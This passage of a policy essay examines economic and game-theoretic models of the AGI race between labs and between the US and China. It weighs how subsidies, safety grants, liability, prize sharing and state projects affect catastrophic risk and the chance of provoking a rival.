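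If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks the other may be irrational enough never to stop, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms could either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can even make early restraint harder for a while, because a firm may prefer not to stop until it has proof that its rival has.

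Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to states. If it does, the guarded national project that Aschenbrenner proposes has a drawback he leaves out of his argument. Hiding a lab's work from Chinese spies may also hide a decision to stop, and then China wouldn't know to pause too. A government could reduce this problem by showing outsiders how much computing power the project uses while protecting its weights and algorithms.

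### What labs do with more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether richer labs are safer. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays its arrival. The paper assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

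If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. The effect of giving every firm more resources depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Extra resources can then make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. Above that number, firms expect to lose from achieving AGI, and extra resources make it more dangerous. They race anyway because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if they dropped out.

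This is the best theoretical argument that public support could improve safety, but it doesn't justify supporting one lab, because the result is about giving every firm more resources. Merging two American labs also wouldn't reduce the field to a few competitors if several Chinese labs remained in the race. David Sacks counted at least five major American companies at the frontier in 2025, and the policy depends on whether the total, including foreign competitors, is below the critical number.

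The result also concerns how dangerous AGI would be when it arrives. More resources always bring it sooner. If a subsidy cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 16 percent but brought AGI forward from eight years away to six, governments would lose two years in which to write laws, strengthen defences or negotiate with China. Those years could be worth more than the 4-percentage-point reduction in risk.

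The finding about the number of competitors isn't settled either. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches a different result. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. A government that wanted to merge labs for safety would need to know which model is closer to the real industry.

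Competition can make companies deploy AI too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies deploy too early when being first is a large advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But they may wait too long because each can learn from the other's experiments without paying for them. Public money for early trials might help in that case, for example if every hospital were waiting for another to test a medical model. It would be harmful where companies were already rushing.

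Cheaper computing power can also make the race either safer or more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Jensen and colleagues (2023) modelled compute prices together with safety subsidies. The two are closely connected because labs need chips both to train models and to test them. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on chips for training and $1 billion on chips for safety experiments. If a subsidy halves the price of chips, the lab can buy twice as many for each purpose. That makes it safer only if the extra experiments reduce the danger by more than the extra training increases it. If the lab instead spends all its savings on training, its safety work falls further behind.

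A government could also build a careful competitor. UChicago Harris reports that, in the Chicago model, a public project that puts safety before speed can improve outcomes, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. Even if they didn't, the project would reduce the risk by sometimes winning in their place. Suppose a private lab that reached AGI first would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a public project would have a 10 percent chance. If the public project had a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk would fall from 40 to 30 percent. But a project that has no chance of winning gives private labs no reason to slow down, and the public AI programmes of 2024 were far too small to win.

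### Conditions a government could attach

A grant labelled "for safety" can fund faster AI development. If a lab planned to spend $4 billion of its own money on safety and receives a $5 billion safety grant, it can spend the whole grant on safety and move its own $4 billion to training. Safety spending then rises by only $1 billion. To prevent this, the government would have to set a minimum for the lab's total safety spending, including the lab's own money. It would also have to define what counts as safety work, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

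Whether payments encourage a lab to keep developing also depends on their timing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bonus for reaching the next level of capability makes further development more attractive, while a fixed payment makes it less attractive. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and could permanently raise that by $200 million with another month of development, at a 1.5 percent risk of disaster. The 2 percent gain outweighs the risk, so the lab continues. If the government also pays it $10 billion a year for as long as the industry survives, the same gain is only 1 percent of its income, and the lab would rather stop. But a rival without such a payment would still continue, so a state would have to pay all its own frontier labs and find some other way to influence foreign ones.

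Many conditions would also be too weak to change a lab's behaviour. For Anthropic, $1 billion was about 12 days of sales in April 2026. If a lab could earn $6 billion by releasing a model three months early, the risk of losing a $2 billion instalment would not stop it. Grid connections and federal land could give a government more influence, since a lab can't easily buy substitutes. But the government would have to be willing to withdraw them, and if it supported the lab out of fear of China, it would hesitate to slow the lab down.

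A legal duty to test models would avoid part of that difficulty, because it would bind every domestic lab, including those that didn't want public money. Government purchasing could reinforce that duty. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Naudé and Dimitri in which taxes on technological development and public procurement reduce the risk of a race within one country. A ministry might, for instance, buy only models that had passed an independent test, though this would influence labs that depend on government contracts more than labs with millions of private customers. Voluntary promises are weaker still, because a company can reverse them when its priorities change. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned.

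One of the two other remedies Tan proposes is to make the developer liable for the damage, but the liability would have to reach twice *D* to close the suicide region. A company worth $1.4 trillion can't pay for a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and if the disaster is bad enough, there may be no court to order payment. Liability can still discourage carelessness that causes smaller accidents, provided the government doesn't promise to cover the losses, as Congress partly did for nuclear power in 1957.

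Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and *D* is 100, giving the follower 40 percent of the value eliminates the suicide region, because both thresholds become 62.5. If *D* is 1,000, the follower needs about 49 percent. A government could require a supported lab to share its profits or give other countries access to its models. But in a race between states the follower is China, and few American politicians would vote to subsidise a lab on condition that China got nearly half the benefit.

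It is also unclear whether paying for safety research makes a race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that a partial improvement in safety can backfire, because a state may deploy a powerful system that it previously thought too dangerous. In one of their examples, where enmity between the states is low, reducing the chance of disaster in each deployment from just above 17 percent to just below it raises the overall risk, because both states then deploy their most capable systems at every stage. Larger improvements reduce the risk. Smaller ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because states are then already deploying their most dangerous systems.

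*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more favourable to safety research. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause, and they are in danger only when the leading technology exceeds what current safety methods can handle. Faster progress in safety makes it easier for them to agree on a safe pace, since a leader that pauses can resume sooner. But a race remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can. A government could therefore combine safety research with release rules, so that labs don't use each safety improvement as a reason to deploy something more dangerous.

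### Whether support would provoke the rival

After conversations in China, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, claimed that an American state project to build AGI would provoke a Chinese one. This is plausible because American officials have often treated Chinese programmes as a reason to start their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a similar claim in their case for restraint. But Todd's conversations are weak evidence. People willing to discuss AGI with a foreign visitor may have little influence on the Politburo. Anyone in China who wants to discourage an American project has a reason to predict a strong reaction, and even honest, well-informed people often misjudge what their government will do in a crisis.

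China is committed to making chips and putting AI to use, but there is little sign so far of a Chinese state programme aimed at AGI. China may still be undecided about superintelligence, and an American crash programme could influence that decision. This weakens the usual argument that American restraint would change nothing because China is already committed.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can show how much depends on which side is right. In this example, the leading American lab is 0.3 ahead of its Chinese rival, enmity is 0.6, and everyone's capability is public. American support adds 0.15 to the lead, and an expanded Chinese programme subtracts 0.15. The chance of disaster in each case is as follows.

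| | China doesn't expand | China expands |
|---|---|---|
| No American support | 50% | 75% |
| American support | 25% | 50% |

If China would expand anyway, support cuts the risk from 75 percent to 50. If support causes China to expand, the risk stays at 50 percent and the money is wasted. Support would make a disaster more likely in this example only if China's response were larger than the American programme or the two countries became more hostile. If enmity rose to 0.9 as both expanded, the risk would be 67 percent, and support would be worthwhile only if it had less than a 60 percent chance of provoking China. These figures assume that the American lab uses its extra lead to improve safety. If it used the lead to move faster, support would have no safety benefit to weigh against the danger of provoking China.

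Experiments could help test how people behave in such races, although most designs leave out something important. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game between two companies. In each round, a company chooses a safe step that moves it forward by 1 or an unsafe step that moves it forward by 1.5. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but every unsafe step makes it more likely that the winner suffers a setback. People's choices varied more than those of the leading language models, which followed more extreme policies. A war game that used such models in place of officials could therefore miss much of the variety in how real governments would react.

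The game can't settle the argument about provocation, because its players represent companies and only the winner risks a setback. A disaster that also hurt the loser would change the incentives, as it does in the models. A survey experiment could test the claim more directly by giving Chinese policy experts the same briefing, telling half of them about a new American state project as well, and asking each group what it would advise. But advice given in a survey has no consequences, and it may differ from what the same people would recommend in a real dispute.

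China's reaction probably also depends on the form of support. A faster grid connection looks much like ordinary industrial policy, and better protection against spies doesn't threaten China's deterrent. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that the congressional commission proposed in 2024 would be much harder for Beijing to ignore, because its stated purpose would be to reach AGI first.
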